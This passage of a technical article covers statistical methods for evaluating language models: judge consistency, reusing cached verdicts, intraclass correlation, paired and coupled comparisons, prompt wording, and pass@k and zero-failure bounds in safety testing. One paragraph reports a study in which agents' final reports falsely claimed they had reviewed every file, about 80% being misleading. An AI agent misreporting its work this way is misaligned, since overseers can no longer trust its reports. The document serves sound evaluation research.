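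These mistakes have little effect on a failure rate if the evaluator labels every distinct text before grouping them. Grouping first is risky. If one of the five harmful answers ends up in the group of 95 refusals and the judge labels the whole group from one text, the measured rate becomes 4% if that text is a refusal and 100% if it is the harmful answer.

### One verdict for identical text

After identical responses are grouped, a judge could evaluate a refusal that appears 95 times just once. Whether that verdict can stand for all 95 copies depends on how the judge makes mistakes.

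The calculation is similar to the one for copied responses. Let q be the probability that the judge wrongly labels a particular refusal as harmful, and let n be the number of copies. If each copy is judged in a separate call, the expected number of errors is nq, with variance nq(1 − q). If all the copies share one call, there are either no errors or n, so the mean is still nq but the variance is n²q(1 − q), n times as large.

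For 95 copies and a 1% error rate, the results are:

| Method | Judge calls | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | 95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 38% |
| One shared verdict | 1 | 0.95 | 9.45 | 99% |
| Majority of three, shared | 3 | 0.03 | 1.64 | 99.97% |

The shared verdict is usually right, while separate verdicts usually include an error or two. But in one case in 100, the shared verdict is wrong, so all 95 refusals are counted as failures and the measured rate jumps from 5% to 100%. Sharing the majority of three verdicts takes three calls instead of 95 and produces fewer errors on average.

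Judging each distinct text once is therefore harmless when the judge always labels the same input the same way, because q is then 0 or 1 and both variances are zero. If the judge varies, one verdict still gives the same expected rate, but it has to count as one observation of the judge, not 95. Larsen's results suggest checking the judge's consistency separately for each model.

The formula assumes the judge is equally likely to err on every call. A 1% error rate could also mean that the judge always mislabels one refusal in 100 because of how the refusal is worded. In that case, 95 separate calls about an affected refusal produce 95 errors, just as a shared call would. Separate calls reduce only the part of the error that changes from call to call.

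A verdict can be reused only if the judge's whole input also matches, including the prompt that the model was answering. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests in disguised form. "I can't help with that" is the right answer to a harmful request but the wrong answer to a harmless one, and storing verdicts by response alone would give both the same label. If 1,000 prompts all produced the same refusal, a single wrong verdict would also affect every one of them.

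Verdicts also depend on the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, rewording the instructions changed the measured rate of harmful responses on copyright requests by 39.6 percentage points, but left the rate on harassment requests at zero. An evaluator who changes the instructions should therefore discard the old verdicts. Evaluators also shouldn't reuse a response's verdict for a paraphrase or translation without checking it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats a judge's agreement across such versions as something to measure rather than assume.

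### How consistent are judges?

Recent studies have asked judges about identical text many times, with very different results. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges choose the better of two stored answers, ten times each at temperature 0. On average, two verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same item disagreed 0.13% of the time on one benchmark, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed 9.71% of the time on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed on only about one item in eight, but on those items two verdicts disagreed about 40% of the time. Judge errors therefore cluster on close calls, and a clear refusal is probably much safer to judge once than a borderline answer.

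Most of this noise averaged out in the totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in its top one, three and five in all ten runs. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs on one benchmark. Ayyagari adds that the cloud platform might have answered some repeated calls from a cache, which would hide changes, so the true rates of change may be higher.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to safety testing. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the final reports of agents that had not opened all the files they were asked to review, and decided whether each agent admitted this, left it out or falsely claimed to have read everything. The researchers had it judge each of 774 runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The share of misleading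 reports was 80.4% with single verdicts and 81.1% when averaged over repeats.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found much less consistency in two older OpenAI models. Over 50 trials at temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict, and it took 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the changes may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

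A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with response caching off, so that repeats were new draws. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, yet they were among the judges most biased by an answer's position. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical scores in all three trials for 97.3% of responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings.

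*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) measured both kinds of error in a judge that detects refusals. When GPT-5 mini judged the same 100 stored responses again, two verdicts changed. Compared with human labels, it overreported refusals by 4.1 percentage points for requests in text and 7.8 for requests in images. Repeating the judge's calls would average out the occasional changes but would not correct the overreporting.

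### Airbnb's cached verdicts

Saberidokht explains in *From weeks to a day* that, at the rental company Airbnb, the same judge's results drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the improvements the company hopes to detect are only 1% to 3%. More than half of the outputs from different candidate models were identical strings. Airbnb therefore saves each score under a key made up of the test item, the model's output, the judge's configuration and the metric, and reuses the score whenever all four match.

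Reusing stored verdicts makes comparisons more stable. Suppose two models give the same answer to 600 of 1,000 prompts, and a judge mislabels each answer 1% of the time at random. If the judge labels each model's answer separately, its errors on those 600 prompts contribute a standard deviation of about 0.34 percentage points to the difference between the models' scores. Stored verdicts remove this contribution because both models receive the same label, even when it is wrong.

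Saberidokht rejects majority voting because it converges on the judge's usual opinion, which may be inaccurate. Majority voting does preserve systematic bias, but a stored verdict has the same bias and also keeps its random error. If the judge mislabeled an answer by chance on the first call, every later evaluation repeats the mistake. The scores then agree perfectly from run to run, and an evaluator could mistake that agreement for accuracy. Saberidokht does not compare the stored scores with human ratings, which would test whether they are accurate.

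A wrong stored verdict also does more damage when it covers more copies of an output. At Airbnb, a stored verdict probably covers only a few candidate models that gave the same answer to one item, so a mistake has a limited effect. A safety evaluator who runs each prompt 100 times might apply one verdict to 95 outputs. In that case, stored verdicts don't help compare two models unless both use the same refusal. If model A always refuses with one wording and model B with another, a wrong verdict on A's refusal makes A look far more dangerous than B, and rerunning the evaluation will repeat the error every time.

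An evaluator can get most of both benefits by asking the judge several times about each distinct text, storing all the verdicts and reusing their average. In the example with 95 identical refusals and five harmful answers, five verdicts on each of the six texts would take 30 calls instead of 100. Disagreement among a text's verdicts would also suggest that it is borderline. To catch systematic bias, someone has to read the responses, starting with the most frequent. Reading the one common refusal checks 95 of the 100 labels.

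## How much evidence do repeated runs of the same prompt add?

An evaluator usually learns less about a model from ten fresh runs of one prompt than from one run of each of ten different prompts. The size of the difference depends on how much the prompts vary and on whether the evaluator wants to know about those particular prompts or a wider population of prompts.

Suppose a safety test has 100 prompts, each run ten times, and scores a safe answer 1 and an unsafe one 0. Suppose also that each prompt has its own probability of a safe answer, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Most models are more consistent than this, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

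### Variance between and within prompts

The measured average can be wrong because the evaluator happened to choose easy or hard prompts, or because the model happened to answer them unusually well or badly. Let pᵢ be the probability of a safe answer to prompt i. The average of K independent runs of that prompt varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. If the evaluator drew the prompts at random from a wider population, pᵢ varies too. Call its variance B, for "between prompts", and call the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) W, for "within prompts". The mean score over n prompts then has variance

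(B + W/K) / n

For probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, depends on what the 1,000 answers are and what the evaluator wants to estimate:

| Situation | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh runs per prompt, wider population | (1/12 + 1/60)/100 | 3.16 points |
| The same data, wrongly treated as 1,000 independent answers | (1/4)/1,000 | 1.58 points |
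| Ten copies of one answer per prompt, wider population | (1/4)/100 | 5.00 points |
| Ten fresh runs per prompt, these 100 prompts only | (1/6)/1,000 | 1.29 points |

An evaluator who treats the answers as independent will report a 95% interval that is half as wide as it should be and contains the population average only about 67% of the time. If the answers are copies from a response cache, an interval calculated the same way will contain the average only about 46% of the time.

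For the fixed set of 100 prompts, B drops out of the standard error because the evaluator has tested every prompt of interest. A standard error of 1.29 points is then correct, but it does not cover uncertainty about new prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that several agent benchmarks publish intervals based only on repeated runs of the same tasks. OpenAI does this too, and warns in its GPT-5 system card that such intervals can be too narrow.

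### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ = B / (B + W)

In the example it is (1/12)/(1/4), or one third. Substituting ρ into the variance formula gives the variance for nK independent answers multiplied by

1 + (K − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With ten runs it is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information about the wider population as single answers to 250 different prompts. If all ten answers to each prompt were identical, the correlation would be 1 and the design effect would be 10, so the 1,000 answers would carry only as much information as 100.

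The earlier example of 1,000 prompts with a 10% failure rate covers both extremes. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, ρ is 0 and a repeated run adds as much evidence as a new prompt. If 100 prompts always fail and the rest never do, ρ is 1 and a repeated run adds no evidence.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the correlation for agents by running each question 64 times. They used all 165 validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use with three levels of difficulty, and 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and runs that timed out counted as wrong. The last column below applies the design effect to ten runs:

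| Benchmark | Model (with web search) | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Ten runs of one question are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 1.7 questions |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 1.3 questions |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 2.7 questions |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 1.5 questions |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 1.3 questions |
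| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 1.8 questions |

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of a reliable agent, and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. This rule is doubtful because the correlation also depends on how much the questions differ. A model that fails every prompt 1% of the time has a correlation of zero, yet two runs of the same prompt get the same verdict 98% of the time. Average accuracy can hide such differences too. Models that NIST tested scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but they answered individual questions more consistently in one set, which also had more variation between questions. An evaluator who cares about consistency should report W itself.

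### Calculating the error from test results

An evaluator can estimate the standard error for a wider population without knowing the true probabilities. If every prompt has the same number of runs, the evaluator can average each prompt's runs and calculate the ordinary standard error of the 100 averages, because their spread already includes both kinds of variance. This method gives the right answer, 5 points, even if the ten runs are copies and the evaluator doesn't know it, because copying makes the prompt averages more spread out. The calculation for a fixed set fails in that case. Copies never differ, so the estimates of W and the standard error are both zero, when the true standard error is 4.08 points.

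Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that treats all runs as independent. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, it would produce a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points around the average. The interval in their results table is ±8.5 points, which matches a calculation from the average score on each of the 50 questions.

Clustered standard errors extend the method to unequal numbers of runs and to related prompts. For N scores in total, the variance of the mean is approximately

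(1/N²) Σ (sum of deviations from the mean within each cluster)²

where the outer sum runs over the clusters. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up before the squaring and the error grows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this to tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

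These figures are for related questions, not repeated runs. Chandrahas (2026), whose software library *evalci* calculates such errors, cites Miller's threefold increase as an effect of repeated sampling, but the increase from repeated runs depends on their number and on ρ. Safety tests often have clusters of both related questions and repeated runs. If an evaluator inserts 20 harmful requests into each of five attack templates and runs each prompt ten times, the templates should be the clusters for any claim about new templates. Five clusters are too few for a reliable estimate, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds.

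Bootstrapping by prompt works for statistics that have no simple error formula. The computer draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten runs of each. It recalculates the statistic, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Engineers at the job-search company Indeed compared this with other ways of bootstrapping, using simulated models with an accuracy of 70% on 200 inputs. They repeated the simulation 2,000 times for each method:

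| Method | Intervals that contained the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| One run per input | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Five runs, keeping them together | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Five runs, also resampling within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Five runs, using one at random each time | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Majority answer of five runs | 0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling runs within each input counts the run-to-run variation roughly twice. Scoring the majority answer fails because, like using Larsen's majority labels, it changes what is being measured. If a model choosing between two possible answers is right 70% of the time on a prompt, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time.

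The intraclass correlation in this simulation was only about 0.025, so treating all 1,000 runs as independent would have made the intervals 5% too narrow. The simulation is therefore a weak test of the error caused by ignoring prompts altogether, although its results do favour keeping each prompt's runs together over the more elaborate methods.

Estimating B or ρ takes an extra step that estimating the standard error does not. The variance of the prompt averages includes W/K as well as B, so the evaluator has to subtract W/K. With two runs per prompt in the running example, skipping this step would give a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.33. Wang found that skipping it when comparing two models on five answers per question made estimates of the variance between questions wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

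Mustahsan and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract W/K, which probably explains a pattern they attribute to regression to the mean. Their estimate of the correlation for GPT-5 on GAIA level 1 fell from 0.797 with two runs to 0.774 with 64. The missing subtraction alone would produce an estimate of about 0.796 with two runs. A corrected formula may therefore need fewer than the eight to 32 runs they recommend for measuring the correlation.

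Some evaluators run a fixed set of prompts a few times and calculate the standard deviation of the total scores. This wastes information because it reduces each run to a single number. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, calculating the variance within each question and then averaging gave estimates with about 1/500 of the variance, because it combined 100 separate estimates of the same variation instead of relying on five totals.

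### More prompts or more runs?

If prompts are free and only calls to the model cost money, one run per prompt is best for estimating a population average. When the total number of calls, nK, is fixed, adding prompts shrinks B/n and leaves the formula's second term, W/(nK), unchanged. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. In the running example, 1,000 calls give a standard error of 1.58 points with 1,000 prompts, 3.16 with 100 and 9.22 with ten.

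Good test prompts do cost money, because someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one run, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

K = √(cW/B)

In the example, W is twice B, so the best number of runs per prompt is ten when a prompt costs as much as 50 runs, and two when it costs as much as two runs.

Extra runs also bring diminishing returns. With the same uniform distribution, Miller calculates that two runs cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For 100 prompts, the standard error therefore cannot fall below 2.89 points. Indeed recommends starting with three or five runs, which is enough to estimate ρ and decide whether more would help.

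For a fixed benchmark, the evaluator should run every prompt once before repeating any. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for testing only m of N fixed prompts. It multiplies the variance between prompts by an extra factor of 1 − m/N, which is zero when the test covers every prompt. With 100 calls and 100 fixed prompts, running each prompt once gives a standard error of 4.08 points, while running a random 50 twice each gives about 5. Once every prompt has a run, further runs of the full set reduce the remaining error toward zero.

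Questions need not all get the same number of runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. The evaluator first runs each question a few times to estimate these standard deviations, then allocates the remaining runs. In the running example, the best possible allocation of 1,000 runs would reduce the fixed-set standard error only from 1.29 to 1.24 points.

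The gain can be much larger when most prompts never fail, but then the method has a serious flaw. Suppose a prompt fails 5% of the time and the pilot uses three runs. As calculated earlier, there is an 86% chance that all three will be safe. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the prompt gets no more runs and its recorded failure rate stays at 0%. If the pilot does include a failure, the prompt gets many more runs, which bring its recorded rate down towards 5%. Averaged over many such prompts, the measured failure rate would approach 0.7% instead of 5%. A safety evaluator could avoid this by using the pilot only to plan the test, giving every prompt some new runs, and calculating the failure rate from the new runs alone.

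### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce run-to-run variation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Lowering it may turn variance within prompts into variance between prompts, which more runs cannot reduce.

Suppose each answer in the running example is a single token, either "safe" or "unsafe". Under greedy decoding, a prompt that had a 51% chance of a safe answer always gets one. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for the wider population is then 5 points whether the evaluator runs each prompt once or 1,000 times, compared with 3.16 points for ten runs per prompt at the original temperature.

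The average stays at 50% in this case only because the distribution is symmetrical. In another of Miller's examples, the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1. Greedy decoding raises the average from 67% to 75% and makes the variance between questions about five times as large.

Wang's measurements show variance shifting between run-to-run variation and the choice of questions, as Miller predicts. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the uncertainty in comparisons between models came from run-to-run variation at temperature 0.8, while at 0.2 most of it came from the choice of questions. The total uncertainty was about the same at both temperatures.

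When a single token decides the score, Miller recommends reading its probability directly, which removes the variance between runs of the same prompt without changing the model's behaviour. This method rarely suits safety tests, because a judge usually needs the whole answer and token probabilities are unavailable for many hosted models.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models, X and Y, answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract their average scores on each prompt and calculate the standard error of those differences. A prompt that is hard for both models then has little effect on the comparison. The variance of the measured difference is

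(D + (W(X) + W(Y))/K) / n

where D is the variance between prompts of the true difference in their success probabilities. If both models have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, D is 1/12. For 100 prompts and ten runs, the standard error is 3.42 points, compared with 4.47 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. With one run per prompt, pairing helps less, reducing the error only from 7.07 to 6.45 points, because most of the variance comes from the runs.

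Wang measured these variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. Variation between runs was usually larger than variation from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the runs. The intraclass correlation of the difference between two models' scores was therefore typically below 0.2, which means ten runs of one problem gave at least as much evidence as 3.6 new problems run once each.

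Pairing and repeated runs work best together. For two typical models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can establish is 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this minimum to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang cautions that enough averaging can make even a trivial difference statistically significant, and that results from tests of correctness may not carry over to other tests.

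A small pilot can show whether extra runs will help a particular comparison. Indeed compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on 1,351 mathematics questions, running each version five times at temperature 0. For Gemma 3 12B, the difference had an intraclass correlation of 0.89, and five runs gave an interval 97% as wide as the interval from a single run. For Qwen 3 8B, the correlation was 0.02, and the five-run interval was 46% as wide.

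Before starting, an evaluator can use power analysis to find out how many prompts a comparison needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + (W(X) + W(Y))/K) / δ²

With the values above, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,018 prompts with ten runs each, or 3,634 prompts with one run each. The single-run design needs more prompts but only about a third as many calls. If the evaluator has only 100 prompts, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 18 points with one run per prompt and 9.6 with ten. Either test could easily miss a new model version that gives unsafe answers 5 points more often.

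In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no run-to-run variation. That figure uses D = 1/9, but the example's assumed correlation of 0.5 gives D = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions.

A ranking of many models involves many comparisons, so some differences will look significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. The individual answers were not public, so the analysis was unpaired. A paired analysis would probably have found fewer non-significant gaps.

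### Giving both models the same random choices

Comparing two models on the same prompts removes variation due to the choice of prompts, but each model's tokens are still sampled with separate randomness. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduce this remaining variation by using the same random numbers for both models. They sample tokens with the method described earlier for SGLang, so when both models assign the same probabilities at a given position in the text, the models produce the same token.

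Suppose a model has two plausible first tokens in response to a dangerous prompt, one leading to refusal and the other to compliance. Model X complies with probability 10% and model Y with probability 8%. With separate random numbers, exactly one of them complies in 16.4% of paired runs, and the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.164. With shared random numbers, Y complies only when X does, so they differ in 2% of runs and the variance is 0.020. The evaluator therefore needs about one eighth as many runs for the same precision. Each model still complies at its usual rate, because sharing random numbers changes only how their answers are paired.

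Using the same random numbers for both models reduces the number of samples needed when those numbers tend to make both models succeed or both fail. The models' scores then have a positive covariance, which makes the estimated difference between them more precise, as with the shared answers in Cache Saver. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the covariance is positive for questions with two possible one-token answers, and for a wider class of one-token answers if the models' probabilities are close enough.

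The experiments also covered longer answers. On MMLU's college computer science questions, sharing random numbers between Llama models with one and three billion parameters reduced the samples needed for the same error by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and sharing made no difference.

The method therefore suits comparing a model before and after a small change, such as compression or a new round of safety training. The models must share a vocabulary of tokens, and the evaluator must control the sampling or have access to the token probabilities. That last requirement rules out most outside tests of hosted models.

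The analysis has to take the shared randomness into account. The evaluator should subtract the two scores for each prompt and seed, average these differences for each prompt, and calculate the standard error from the prompt averages. The variance is then

(D + (W(X) + W(Y) − 2C)/K) / n

where C is the average covariance within prompts between the two models' scores on the same seed. The usual formula for paired comparisons assumes that C is zero. For runs of the prompt above, it would make the standard error 2.9 times too large and hide the benefit of sharing. If the evaluator instead averages the two models' failure rates, ignoring C makes the reported error too small.

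Each combination of prompt and run also needs its own seed, which both models share. If every prompt used the same seed, a lucky set of random numbers could affect the whole test, and adding prompts would not average out that luck, though the formula assumes it does.

Shared randomness can change a ranking based on how often one model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, where three models produce the better answer with these probabilities:

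| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate randomness | Win rate, shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 has the highest average but comes last with separate randomness, while the ranking with shared randomness matches the averages. The rankings won't always follow this pattern, but the example shows that a win rate depends on how the evaluator pairs the answers. More samples won't remove the disagreement between the two rankings. In a test with 500 real questions and ten seeds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed version of itself when randomness was separate, but ranked first alone when it was shared.

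### The wording of the prompt

Repeated runs of one prompt don't show how the model would respond to a different wording. If an evaluator puts every request into the same template, the choice of template can raise or lower the whole score, and adding requests or runs won't average this out. If the choice of a single template adds variance V to the overall score, averaging over t templates, each applied to every request, reduces that added variance to V/t.

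Suppose template choice shifts the score in the running example with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average score from ten runs with one template has a standard error of 3.74 points, instead of 3.16, as an estimate for the wider population of requests and templates. Using ten templates with one run each takes the same number of calls and reduces the standard error to about 3.22, or slightly less if rewording also changes which requests are hard. Rewording a prompt is therefore usually better than repeating it when the evaluator wants an average over wordings.

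Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on versions of prompts that differed in ways that should not have changed the meaning. The models' scores often overlapped so much that an evaluator could have made a different model look best by choosing which version to use. They recommend trying 100 versions on a cheap model, then finding the smallest number of versions whose average score is within one percentage point of the full average at least 90% of the time. That number varied with both the benchmark and the model, so a number taken from one test may not suit another.

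Messing found a smaller effect on a sample of 200 MMLU questions. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the token limit cut off many answers before the model had given one. Counting these as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%. Messing excluded that version because it changed the answer format, so the result depends heavily on which wordings count as equivalent.

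Messing also compared ways of using the same number of calls on this sample. Running each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added questions first and new wordings once the questions ran out. At the larger call counts, this plan also had about half the error of asking every question once in a single wording. The single-wording approach could not improve after it had used all 200 questions.

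Repeated calls can also add little when scoring safety tests. Messing had three judges label 141 responses to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using five versions of the judges' instructions and eight repeats. Differences between judges, including their different reactions to particular responses and instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average, while repeated calls to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with a single call per response, using three judges and three versions of the instructions once each took nine times as many calls and cut the estimated standard error by 49%. The full design took 120 times as many calls and cut it by only another 5%. The models' responses were fixed, so these results don't show how much those responses would vary between runs.

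For some safety questions, averaging over wordings would be a mistake. A jailbreak may work only because of its exact phrasing, and an evaluator who averages its success rate with those of ten paraphrases will underestimate the danger of the version people are sharing. The evaluator instead needs repeated runs of the original prompt and a standard error that covers only that prompt.

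## What can one set of runs show about many attempts?

The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits cases where one success is enough, such as an attacker who can resend a jailbreak. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way to estimate it. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for agents in jobs such as customer service. It suits cases where an agent must behave safely every time, such as when a company lets it handle payments.

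Both measures come from tests of ability, so safety evaluators have to decide what counts as success. If success means a harmful answer, pass@k is the attacker's chance of getting at least one in k attempts. If success means safe behavior, pass^k is the chance that all k runs are safe. For a single prompt, the two chances add up to 100%.

### Estimating k attempts from stored runs

Suppose an evaluator runs one prompt m = 10 times and gets c = 2 harmful answers. To estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer in k = 5 attempts, the evaluator can consider every possible group of five runs. There are 252 such groups, and 56 of them contain only safe answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. The general formula is

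pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The matching estimate of the chance that all k answers are harmful is C(c, k)/C(m, k). Here it is zero, because no group of five can consist of two harmful answers.

Any five independent runs can represent five attempts, so each group of five contains at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability that a single run gives a harmful answer. The fraction of all such groups that contain one therefore has this probability as its expected value, even though the groups overlap.

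Inserting the observed rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives only 0.672. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that this shortcut consistently underestimates. It is equivalent to drawing five results from the ten with replacement, so one safe answer can count as two attempts, as it would with a response cache. If p really is 20%, the chance of at least one failure in five attempts is 67%, which the shortcut matches when a test finds two failures. But other tests of the same prompt will find none, one or four. Over many ten-run tests, the shortcut averages 59%, while the group method averages 67%.

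The same shortcut makes a long series of safe runs look too likely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it to estimate pass^20 from 20 runs. A task with 19 successes then contributes 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, to the total, whereas the group method would count it as zero.

One set of m runs can provide an estimate for every number of attempts k up to m. In the example, the estimates are 20% for one attempt, 38% for two, 53% for three, 78% for five and 98% for eight. Each is right on average because no group uses a run twice. But all five depend on the same count of harmful answers, so chance raises or lowers them together, and they should not be treated as five separate findings. With three harmful answers instead of two, the estimates for one, two and five attempts would have been 30%, 53% and 92%.

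The estimates also differ in precision, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. If p is 20%, the standard deviation of an estimate from ten runs is 13 percentage points for k = 1 and 31 points for k = 10. At k = 10 the runs form only one group, so the estimate must be either 0% or 100%. For k above 10, ten runs are too few to form even one group, and the evaluator needs either more runs or a model of how the rate grows with k.

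All of this assumes that the runs are independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which m is the number of test cases applied to a single program. The equivalent mistake in safety testing would be checking one answer against ten criteria and treating the results as ten attempts. For agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the further condition that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. This condition was not met when AISI agents found accounts that earlier agents had left online. If a program is designed to produce a batch of answers that differ from each other, the formula describes groups drawn from that batch, which may not match what separate attempts would produce.

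### When prompts have different failure rates

Evaluators usually want a figure for a whole set of prompts. To get it, they have to calculate pass@k for each prompt and then average the results. Putting the average failure rate into the formula can give the wrong figure. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 5%, so for ten attempts the formula gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But ten attempts at each prompt will produce at least one failure on nearly all of the ten bad prompts and on none of the others, so the correct figure is about 10%.

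The 40% is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer if an attacker picks one of the 100 prompts at random for each of ten attempts. If the attacker instead picks only once and sends that prompt ten times, the chance is 10%.

Differences in difficulty between test items can make an average success rate a poor guide to results over many attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), one programming agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%, but the measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%.

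Raising the average over prompts to a power overestimates pass@k, while inserting each prompt's observed rate underestimates it. These errors won't generally cancel out.

Differences between prompts can also reverse the ranking of two models as the number of attempts grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example that carries over to safety. Suppose model A fails on three prompts with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and model B fails on them with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%. In a single attempt, model A looks far worse because it fails 53% of the time on average, compared with 13% for model B. After 20 attempts at each prompt, however, an attacker would succeed on an average of 67% of the prompts with model A and 84% with model B, because model A almost never fails on the first prompt.

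### What zero failures can rule out

Many safety tests find no failures at all. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses and proves valid, extends this to any number of failures. It is the highest failure probability that would produce the observed number of failures or fewer at least 5% of the time. With one failure in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

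If the 300 results are 30 independent outputs that a cache returned ten times each, n is 30 and the bound is about 9.5%. A model that fails 5% of the time would pass this test 21% of the time, but would almost never pass one with 300 independent runs.

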